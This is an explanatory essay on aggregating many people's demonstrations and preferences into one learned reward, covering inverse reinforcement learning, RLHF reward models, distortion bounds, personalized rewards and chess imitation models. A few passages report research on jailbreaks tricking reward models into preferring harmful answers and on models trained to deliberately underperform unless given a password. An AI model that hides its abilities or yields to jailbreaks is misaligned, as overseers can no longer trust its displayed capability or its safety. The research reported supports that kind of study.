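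Such a policy can still fail over several steps. Suppose half the drivers signal left at a fork and then go left, while the other half signal right and go right. If the recorded state leaves out the indicator lights, a learner with no memory signals at random and then turns at random. On half its trips it signals one way and goes the other, which no driver did, even though each step on its own matches the log. Giving the learner a memory of its recent actions fixes this, which may be one reason memory helped so much when Mandlekar and colleagues trained a robot on all six operators' demonstrations.

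The other two operations produce a reward. One fits a single reward to everyone's pooled behavior, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does with an unlabeled log. The other recovers a separate reward for each group and sums them, weighted by group size. The two resulting rewards can rank the same options very differently.

### A compromise that comes last

Suppose people choose among three options, A, B and C, with a precision of 5. Sixty percent like A best, 40% like B best, and both groups like C nearly as much as their favorite.

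| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the majority | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reward for the minority | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share of the majority's choices | 72.7% | 0.5% | 26.8% |
| Share of the minority's choices | 0.5% | 72.7% | 26.8% |
| Share of all choices | 43.8% | 29.4% | 26.8% |

C has the highest average reward, but people choose it least often. A single reward fitted to the pooled choices has to reproduce the shares in the last row, so it ranks the options by how often people choose them. At a precision of 5, the fitted reward is about 0.10 higher for A than for C, and about 0.02 higher for B than for C. More data makes the learner more certain of this ranking without correcting it.

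A learner that could separate the two groups would recover each group's rewards up to a constant, and the weighted sum of those rewards would rank C first. The pooled log loses this information because each choice mostly shows which option someone likes best, and little about what they would accept instead.

### Copying the pool and optimizing its reward

The harm depends on how the learner uses the pooled reward. It can imitate the demonstrators, choosing each option as often as they did overall, or it can always choose the option with the highest fitted reward.

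| Policy | Majority's average reward | Minority's average reward | Everyone's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the pool | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Optimize the pooled reward (always A) | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Optimize the average reward (always C) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two policies are almost equally good on average, but the minority gets nothing from the second. Imitation gives the minority its favorite 29% of the time, whereas optimization raises A's share of decisions from 44% to 100%. The same thing happens without a reward function if a learner clones the pooled demonstrations and then always takes the most probable action.

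Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that imitating the pool has a price even when everyone shares a goal. If $N$ demonstrators each provide the same number of trajectories, the policy $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ that standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{pool}}}[r] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[r]$$

where each side is a total discounted reward. The policy does exactly as well as the average demonstrator. This follows because the method matches the average features in the log, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

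Beliaev and Pedarsani use this result to argue against pooling, because the average demonstrator is worse than the best possible policy. But the same reasoning applies to any reward built from the matched features, including each group's own. Measured by the minority's own reward, the pooled policy does as well as the average demonstrator, which is 0.51 in the example. Minorities therefore get some protection, but only until an agent optimizes the fitted reward instead of reproducing the log's averages.

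### Adding rewards requires a common scale

If pooling loses the compromise, recovering the rewards separately and adding them up looks like the obvious remedy. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do something like this in their highway test, where they weight each goal $k$ by its probability given a new trajectory $\tau$ to get a merged reward:

$$r'(s,a) = \sum_k P(k|\tau)\,r_k(s,a)$$

Let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the goal is $k$, the policy earns $\sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$. Averaging over the possible goals gives $\sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\,r'(s,a)$, where $r'$ is the merged reward, so the policy that is best for $r'$ has the highest expected reward.

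Averaging the rewards by probability is a sound way to decide for one driver whose goal is uncertain. Suppose the driver is in a hurry with probability 60%, and cutting into a gap is worth 1 to a hurried driver and −3 to a calm one. The merged reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the learner stays out of the gap, although the driver is probably in a hurry. This assumes that a unit of reward means the same under both goals, which seems reasonable for a single person, who may well choose about as consistently when calm as when hurried.

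The formula still works mathematically if we replace the probabilities with each group's share of a fleet, but the assumption is then much harder to defend. As with the two drivers at amber lights, we can't separate the size of a group's rewards from its precision, and tripling the rewards triples the group's influence on the sum.

Suppose seven drivers prefer the fast road to the quiet road by 1 unit, and three prefer the quiet road by 1 unit. The seven have a precision of 1 and take the fast road 73% of the time, while the three have a precision of 3 and take the quiet road 95% of the time. A learner that assumes everyone has a precision of 1 will infer that the three prefer the quiet road by 3 units each. It will then pick the quiet road, by 9 units to 7. With the correct precisions, it would pick the fast road, by 7 units to 3.

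When different goals are averaged into one reward, people who choose more consistently have more influence on the result. That would be right if they were consistent because they cared more, but they may be more skilled instead. A group whose choices depend on things the sensors didn't record will also look erratic and count for less. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's rule that each person's rewards add up to 1 would remove this effect, but it would also give someone who barely minds which road they take as much influence as someone who minds a great deal.

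When these ten drivers' choices are pooled, the fast road gets 53% of them, so a single fitted reward favors it. A driver who always takes the quiet road adds one choice per trip to the pool, however strongly they prefer it.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyzes this effect for systems that learn from people's comparisons between two options. When the differences between the options' features are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of the individual rewards, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is 0.20 for someone who picks their preferred option 73% of the time and 0.05 for someone who picks it 95% of the time. The fitted reward therefore gives less weight to the most consistent people than a plain average of rewards would.

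In one example, 70% of people slightly prefer an option, valuing it 1 unit above the alternative, and the other 30% strongly oppose it. If the opponents value it 10 units below the alternative, its average value is 2.3 units below. It still wins 51% of comparisons, so it gets the higher pooled reward, and it would even if the opponents disliked it more.

Aouad and colleagues regard the discounting as a mistake because everyone in their model has the same precision, so anyone who chooses more steadily must care more. But the three steady drivers could produce the same log if they were only more precise. In that case, the pooled fit picks the right road and the sum picks the wrong one.

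One proposed way to estimate the average reward is to fit only which option wins more often and ignore by how much. This recovers the right ranking if individual rewards are spread symmetrically around their mean. In simulations without imposed symmetry, using artificial users modeled on real people, the learned reward disagreed with the population average in 8% of comparisons, down from 12%. The method would not help in the 70–30 example, where rewards are far from symmetric and the harmful option still wins more often.

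### Hidden context and the Borda count

Much of the recent research on pooled rewards concerns chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to these choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann model with two options.

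*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as their identity, their goals or the criterion they were asked to apply. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but a great loss to the students who need the grant.

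They prove that when people compare random pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule. For option $a$ in a set of options $\mathcal{A}$, this is

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

or how often $a$ wins against the other options on average. If the hidden context affects every option independently and in the same way, this ranking usually agrees with the average reward. In general, though, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this can happen with just two responses, as in the case of the ten drivers. Under the Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

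Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
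|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time, almost seven times as often as the harmlessness model. This rate came from mixing two criteria without telling the model which one applied, not from anyone deciding it was acceptable.

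They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two mixed together. The drop shows that a learner can detect conflicting criteria without labels.

In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. Compared with the ordinary combined model, the reduction is smaller, from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy falls slightly. These tests measured reward models, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict unusually sharply on jailbreaks, so averaging most other mixtures of human goals would probably do less damage.

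### How far comparisons resemble demonstrations

The Borda result for pairwise comparisons doesn't carry over to demonstrations such as driving logs, even though a demonstration is also a choice among options. In the earlier example with A, B and C, suppose the same people, with the same precision, compare the options in pairs. C beats A 55% of the time and B 70% of the time, so C has the highest Borda count and the fitted reward ranks it first. The reward fitted to their free choices ranks C last. When the majority compare only B and C, they reveal that they like C much better than B. When A is also available, they mostly choose A and reveal much less about the other two.

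A reward fitted to comparisons can also rank a compromise above options with a higher average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4 and medium ones at 1, the second values short ones at 4 and medium ones at 1, and the third values medium ones at 1. All other values are zero. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win just over half of their comparisons against each, so the fitted reward ranks them first.

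The result also depends on which options people compare. Another of Shirali and colleagues' examples has two equally common types of people. Raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses the learner ranks higher, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Researchers found the same sensitivity using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated separate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third of the four answers won under the Borda count, but the last, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. The comparisons were simulated and the choice model was assumed, so the analysis shows that realistic preferences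 can produce the problem, not that it happened in a deployed system.

Driving logs have a similar weakness, because drivers can only choose from the roads available to them. If the quiet road is closed for half the year, the pooled log will contain fewer trips on it. Unless the learner records the closure and accounts for it, it will infer that drivers like the quiet road less than they do.

The impossibility result applies to demonstrations much better than the Borda count does, because it depends on choices by the same person not being linked. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same person allows an approximate correction for differences between people.

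### How far one reward can fall short

Even if a learner can't recover the average reward exactly, its estimate might still be close enough. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large the loss can get. They define distortion as the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the learner's policy, for the worst-case population. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that every person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone compares pairs of options with the same precision $\beta$.

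If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options, no matter how many people take part. This is about 1.08 at a precision of 1, 2.5 at a precision of 5 and 5 at a precision of 10.

The proof uses a minority with one strong preference. Suppose the precision is 5, and 20% of people value option X at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 80% value X at 0 and every other option at 0.1. X has an average reward of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But in comparisons, the minority's strong preference almost exactly cancels the majority's weak one, and every pair of options splits about 50–50. If there are 100 options, the learner can do little better than guess which is X.

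Higher precision makes the problem worse, even though it makes each person's choices more reliable, because no one can choose X more than 100% of the time. At a precision of 5, the minority already picks X over 99% of the time, so a stronger preference for X would barely change its choices.

RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. At high precision, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the minimum. The distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behavior, as developers usually require. Suppose 5% of people value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0, while the other 95% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Almost all comparisons involve c. At a precision of 5, b beats c 5.6% of the time and a beats c 4.2% of the time, so the reward model ranks b above a. If the chatbot's original behavior almost never includes c,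 it has to choose between a and b. It picks b, which has an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for a.

These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. It compares a method that learns one mix of coffees for everyone with one that can serve different groups differently. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with the single mix and 1.08 with the other method. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group got about 78% of what the best fixed mix for its members would have given them. A weak baseline does not explain the difference, because the single mix came from Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove possible.

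*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that a single reward model trained on all users' preferences, including conflicting ones, produced lower welfare than separate models for groups of similar users. When each user gave little feedback, the group models could also beat models that identified every user individually, since an individual reward may have too little data behind it.

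Measuring distortion also requires a common scale for rewards. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. assume that everyone has the same precision and that a reward of 1 means as much to one person as to another. Without these assumptions, there would be no agreed average reward from which to calculate the learner's loss.

### When averaging removes mistakes

The case for combining people's behavior is strongest when they share a goal and make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess. Each network saw only games by players below a rating limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the networks almost always played their most probable move, those with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network with a limit of 1500 did not clearly exceed it. These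 estimates come from 300 games per network against the chess engine Stockfish.

Imitation alone did not produce the improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert is equally likely to act in each situation, a perfect imitation of the pool can't beat the best expert, because the imitation's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani found the same kind of limit for pooled inverse reinforcement learning.

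The networks played better at a low temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely moves. In effect, the players in the training data vote on each move. If one weak player would blunder with the queen and another with a rook, neither blunder gets many votes. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 points.

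This works only if good moves are more common than any particular bad one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. Games by players rated up to 1500 contained less varied moves, which supports this explanation, although the comparison covered only positions that occurred often.

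*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the condition more directly with invented facts. The study simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and chose their wrong answers independently. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones. If 30 of those 80 shared a misconception, that wrong answer would be more common than the right one. The paper also shows that a model can outperform the experts despite shared misconceptions if they write more often about what they know.

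Driving logs may not meet either condition. If most drivers brake late, a majority vote selects late braking, and good drivers do not necessarily drive more often on the difficult roads. Differences in goals are a worse problem. Always taking the most probable action helps a chess network because everyone it learned from wanted to win. In the example with A, B and C, the same rule chooses A every time and discards the minority's goal as though it were a mistake.

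### When a sum of rewards is the right target

Adding up rewards also has a justification that does not require a shared goal. Aouad and colleagues defend the average as a target by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, as does a planner acting on their behalf. If the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

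The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further argument for treating people impartially and a way to put their utilities on a common scale. The rewards also have to represent what people want. If a driver brakes late by mistake and the learner interprets this as a preference, the sum will include a reward for braking late.

Maximizing the average reward can leave a minority with nothing, even when the rewards are added correctly. In the example, adding up the rewards helped the minority because C was worth 0.8 to both groups. If C were worth 0.5 to each, its average reward would be below A's 0.6. A learner that maximized the average would then always choose A, and the minority would get zero. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this conflict to a long-standing disagreement between Harsanyi's utilitarian approach and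 the concern for the worst-off associated with John Rawls.

A rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group would choose C in both versions, but it requires even more from the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of each option's rewards ranks the options the same way for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its choices or how a sum ranks the options, but it can change which group is worst off. To protect the worst-off group, a learner therefore needs to know both the zero point and the unit size of each group's reward scale.

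## Choosing how to act once several goals have been found

A company that has recovered several goals from its driving logs can keep them separate. If a van serves one person at a time, the company can infer that person's goal and have the van act on it. But some decisions affect everyone, such as which road the whole fleet takes past a school. The company then has to combine the goals by some rule or act without settling on one goal. It also has to decide which goals it is willing to serve.

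### Adapting to the person served

Suppose 60% of drivers are hurried and stop at 12% of amber lights, while the rest are calm and stop at 88%. If a new driver stops at two amber lights, the probability that they are calm rises from 40% to 97%. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the same reasoning to infer a new driver's goal in their highway test. Two lights are enough here because earlier trips have shown which goals are common. The method fails for someone whose goal no earlier driver had, because the learner can only assign probability to goals it has already found. It also assumes that people want a van to drive as they do, but someone who drives fast may still prefer to be driven cautiously.

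Chatbot developers face a similar problem, and much of the recent work on adapting to individuals concerns personalized reward models. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced a method known as VPL. One network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons by the same user and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$. A second network scores each response using both the response and $z$. For a user $u$ with comparisons $D_u$, training maximizes

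$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|D_u)}\big[\log P(D_u\,|\,z)\big] \;-\; \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is higher when $z$ helps to predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\kappa$, that grows as the encoder's distribution $q$ moves away from a fixed distribution $p(z)$ shared by all users. The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but VPL needs no other information about each person.

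Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who each judged responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly and an ordinary reward model predicted 49.8%. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The two-type comparison overstates VPL's advantage because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both types agreed. A model that can't tell the users apart can do little better than chance on the remaining pairs.

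Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can end up ignoring $z$, because the penalty vanishes if the encoder gives every user the same distribution, and the second network can predict many choices from the responses alone. In their test with four types of user, this happened at all three penalty sizes. VPL then scored 57.1%, about the same as the ordinary model's 57.4%. To counter this, they create an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices, and train the encoder to place the two at mirror-image values of $z$. This raised accuracy to 62.2%.

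Personalizing for real people is harder. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) presents VRF, which learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each user a weighted average of them. The table shows the percentage of choices that several methods predicted correctly. PAL and LoRe are earlier personalized methods, and PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people judged chatbots' responses.

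| Method | Simulated users with very diverse preferences | Annotators of Reddit summaries | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

On PRISM, the best personalized method beat a single shared reward by less than two points, and VPL did slightly worse than no personalization. The participants may have mostly agreed with one another, or their choices may have been too few or too erratic for any method to learn much from them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

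A method can also fit the people in its training data well but predict new people's choices poorly. PReF (2025) predicted 94.4% of choices for simulated users it had trained on but 81.1% for new ones, well below the 90.5% that the shared reward achieved for new users. Some 2026 methods focus on adapting to new users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to do this from a few examples, while *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) converts a user's past interactions into changes to the language model itself.

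Better inference wouldn't solve every problem with personalization. A van that correctly infers its passenger is in a hurry will cut in front of other people, whose goals it doesn't take into account.

### Choosing a skill level

A learner can also adapt to differences in skill. Maia, the chess program that McIlroy-Young and colleagues built from Lichess games, uses a separate network for each band of player ratings. Its accuracy at predicting people's moves ranged from 46% to just over 52%, and was lowest when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

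Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3. It represents a rating $k$ as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

A player rated 1500 counts as 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". On 884,049 positions from human games, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, the previous best program, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Part of the gain came from giving Maia-3 the last few positions as well as the current one, whereas Maia and Maia-2 are given only the current position.

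Ratings don't capture everything that affects how people play. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that is the same size as Maia-3 but also takes the clock as input. It beat Maia-3 by 1.3 points overall and by 4.9 points when players were almost out of time. Maia-3 had not trained on positions with so little time left, but scrambling the clock information removed most of the new model's advantage there, so the clock does seem to matter. Models can also be fitted to a single player. According to *Matilda* (2026), an early approach needed at least 5,000 of the player's games, whereas a newer one, Maia4All, needs about 20 because it starts from similar players.

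Maia is trained to match players' moves, including the bad ones, so setting it to a high rating does not give it a strong player's goal of winning. If players rated 1900 blunder in 10% of positions of some kind, a perfect imitation of them does too. A program built to win could search for better moves. Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for both imitation and winning. For winning, they trained it on games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself, choosing its moves by searching for a win. The resulting network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela then beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

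Copying an expert can be dangerous if the learner has different abilities. At 20 meters per second, a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds travels 14 meters before braking, so a 15-meter gap to the car ahead may be enough. An automated van that takes 1.2 seconds to react travels 24 meters, so it may hit the car ahead if it copies the driver's gap. It will leave more room if it adopts the driver's goal of avoiding collisions instead.

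Conversely, a model that imitates a weak player may encode more about a position than its moves suggest. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and plays the best move at high ones. They could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every setting. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns this activity into a choice of move. This raised the share of best moves at settings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. They chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting, so the result doesn't mean that a new final layer would make it play well everywhere. It does suggest that the low setting mainly changes how the network uses the information it encodes.

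Language models learn from text by many unidentified writers who knew different things and wrote for different reasons, and a prompt such as "act as a beginner" works somewhat like Maia's rating setting. Jiao and colleagues cite studies in which language models imitated learners at different levels with varying success, and sometimes still reasoned like experts while playing novices. In another study they cite, researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Context can therefore change how much knowledge a model displays without necessarily limiting it to what the writer being imitated would know. The evidence on aims is less direct than this evidence on knowledge and ability. A few of a user's choices can help a reward model predict whether that user favors honesty or helpfulness, but this doesn't show that a prompt makes a language model adopt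 a writer's aims.

Applying Maia's approach to a van would require a rating for each driver. The company could estimate these ratings, but most methods for doing so from unlabeled logs assume that the drivers share a goal. Even an accurate rating would measure only how well a driver pursues their own goal, so choosing the highest rating would not determine which goal the van should serve.

### Combining goals by a stated rule

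When one decision has to serve everybody, the company can at least say how it weighs people's goals. In the earlier example, 60% of people like A best and 40% like B best. Suppose now that C is worth only 0.3 to everyone.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the majority | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reward for the minority | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reward for the worst-off group | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

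Maximizing the average picks A, while maximizing the reward of the worst-off group, a rule called maximin, picks C.

Maximin gives a different answer if the policy can vary its choice. Choosing A half the time and B half the time gives each group 0.5, more than it would get from C. This is possible for a fleet that can alternate between two roads, but not for a company choosing where to build a single depot.

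*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to chatbots. The method first sorts users into groups, using a version of expectation-maximization that assigns each user entirely to one group. It learns a reward for each group, then repeatedly finds the group that the current chatbot serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. The method requires identity labels, the number of groups, and rewards on a common scale.

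In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the users. Each of three tests mixed two groups, A and B, with different preferences. The figures show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favored the trained chatbot's responses over the original chatbot's.

| Method | Test 1: A / B | Test 2: A / B | Test 3: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
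| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten A users per B user | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Group B clearly did badly under a single reward when it was a small minority. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher than that row for all six groups, by about one to eight points, which makes some benefit likely, though the test used only 50 prompts. The table does not show how well the method would find and protect a group outnumbered ten to one.

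In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single-reward chatbot wrote positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easier case than the choice between A and B, because a review can easily be both positive and short, so neither group had to give anything up.

*MPO* (2025) points out that maximin is closely related to a weighted sum of rewards. It amounts to choosing the best policy against the least favorable weights. In the example, those weights are 50% for each group, regardless of the groups' sizes. If the minority shrank from 40% of people to 1%, maximin would still alternate equally between A and B. The average reward would be 0.5, whereas always choosing A would give 0.99.

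Some people would accept this tradeoff to protect a small group, but maximin also makes the outcome depend heavily on how the learner sorts people into groups. If the learner mistakes a few erratic drivers for a group with its own goal, that imaginary group can have as much influence as everyone else combined. Shirali and colleagues' result also implies that the learner can't tell from people's choices alone which group is worst off.

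Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers other rules. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that it could help combine diverse preferences. A company that adopts a voting rule can state it in advance, and theorists have already identified many ways such rules can fail. Poddar and colleagues object that this work doesn't provide a technical method for modeling the preferences.

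The theory also doesn't identify one correct rule. In the example, A wins if people vote for their favorite, but C wins unanimously if they approve every option worth at least 0.3 to them. Majority voting may not produce a winner. If a third of drivers rank three roads A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

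An unlabeled log adds another difficulty because it doesn't show which driver made each trip. If every trip counts as a vote, a driver with 500 trips has 50 times the influence of a driver with 10. Giving each driver one vote requires identity labels.

### Acting while the goal is uncertain

The driver in the earlier example is in a hurry with probability 60%. Cutting into a gap is worth 1 to a hurried driver and −3 to a calm one, and staying out is worth 0 to both. The van therefore does better on average by staying out, and would do better by cutting in only if the probability of a hurry were above 75%.

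The van could also ask the driver. If the driver answers truthfully, the van cuts in 60% of the time and stays out otherwise, for an average reward of 0.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 0.6. If the probability of a hurry were 95%, cutting in without asking would already earn 0.8 on average, and asking would raise this to only 0.95, so asking would not be worthwhile with a penalty of 0.2.

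Poddar and colleagues choose the comparison questions whose answers should reveal the most about $z$, typically those on which users disagree. In their simulations, this halved the number of questions the learner needed to adapt equally well.

Asking the driver also takes time. At 20 meters per second, a van travels 60 meters while its driver thinks for three seconds, and the gap may have closed by then. Handing the driver the controls avoids guessing the driver's goal, but it brings back the driver's mistakes, such as always braking late.

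A more cautious policy takes only actions that are acceptable under every plausible goal. It needs a list of goals and a standard of what is acceptable under each, but not exact probabilities. If a calm driver would find cutting in unacceptable, the van doesn't cut in even when there is a 95% chance that the driver is in a hurry, and it gives up an average reward of 0.8 each time. It can avoid this loss only if somebody decides that a 5% chance of the driver being calm is too small to count as plausible.

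Adding goals to the list can only shrink the set of acceptable actions, and may leave none. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, for example, raises the possibility that drivers want the opposite of what they pursue. If a learner took that possibility seriously, no action would suit both the normal and the reversed goal. Stopping is not always a safe default either, especially in the middle of a highway.

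A learner that asks only when it is unsure needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty. On PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for the shared reward model, and the VRF paper reports 2.7 points for its own method. This improvement is larger than the one in accuracy, and it may matter more to a system that has to decide whether to ask. But the gap covers only predictions of choices, so a model can be rightly confident that a driver will brake early and still be wrong about why.

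### Whose demonstrations count

In the highway simulator of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the "Demolition" and "Nasty" drivers were skilled by the usual definition, since their actions consistently served their goal of hitting other cars. A filter that removed only unskilled drivers would keep them. If the learner were given a new recording of the Demolition driver instead of the student, it would also aim to hit cars.

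Rules for combining goals don't reliably solve this. Averaging gives the Demolition drivers influence in proportion to their numbers. Maximin, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, may give them more. If they are the worst-off group under safe driving, raising their reward means hitting some cars.

A filter based on agreement with the majority would remove the Demolition drivers if they were rare, but it would also remove harmless minorities. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers take the fast road and drive normally, five hit other cars, and five take the quiet road to avoid a school. The two small groups can be equally consistent, in which case a filter based only on frequency and consistency would treat them the same. ILEED judges skill against a single best policy, so it would probably rate both groups as unskilled. If most drivers sped past the school, a majority filter would keep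 the speeding drivers and might remove those who slowed down.

The mathematics of a mixture model shows why more data wouldn't help. The model is fitted by maximizing the first expression below, and the van then acts on the reward in the second:

$$\sum_{\tau} \log \sum_k \rho_k P_k(\tau) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{van}}(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(s,a)$$

The shares $\rho_k$ describe how common each group is, while the weights $w_k$ determine how much the van serves each group's goal. The weights don't appear in the first expression, so changing them doesn't affect the fit, even if the Demolition group's weight is set to zero. The company can set the weights equal to the shares, but that is also a choice about whose goals matter.

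Deleting the Demolition drivers' trips before training changes the likelihood only because it is then computed over fewer trips. Deleting every trip would maximize the likelihood, so a higher likelihood doesn't justify deleting data.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues motivate their work with surveillance systems that classify people as "normal" or "threatening" by their inferred intentions. Clustering can separate people who wait around in a train station from people who buy tickets and leave, but somebody has to decide whether waiting is threatening, using knowledge or values that the trajectories don't contain. Many of the people who wait may be there to meet a passenger.

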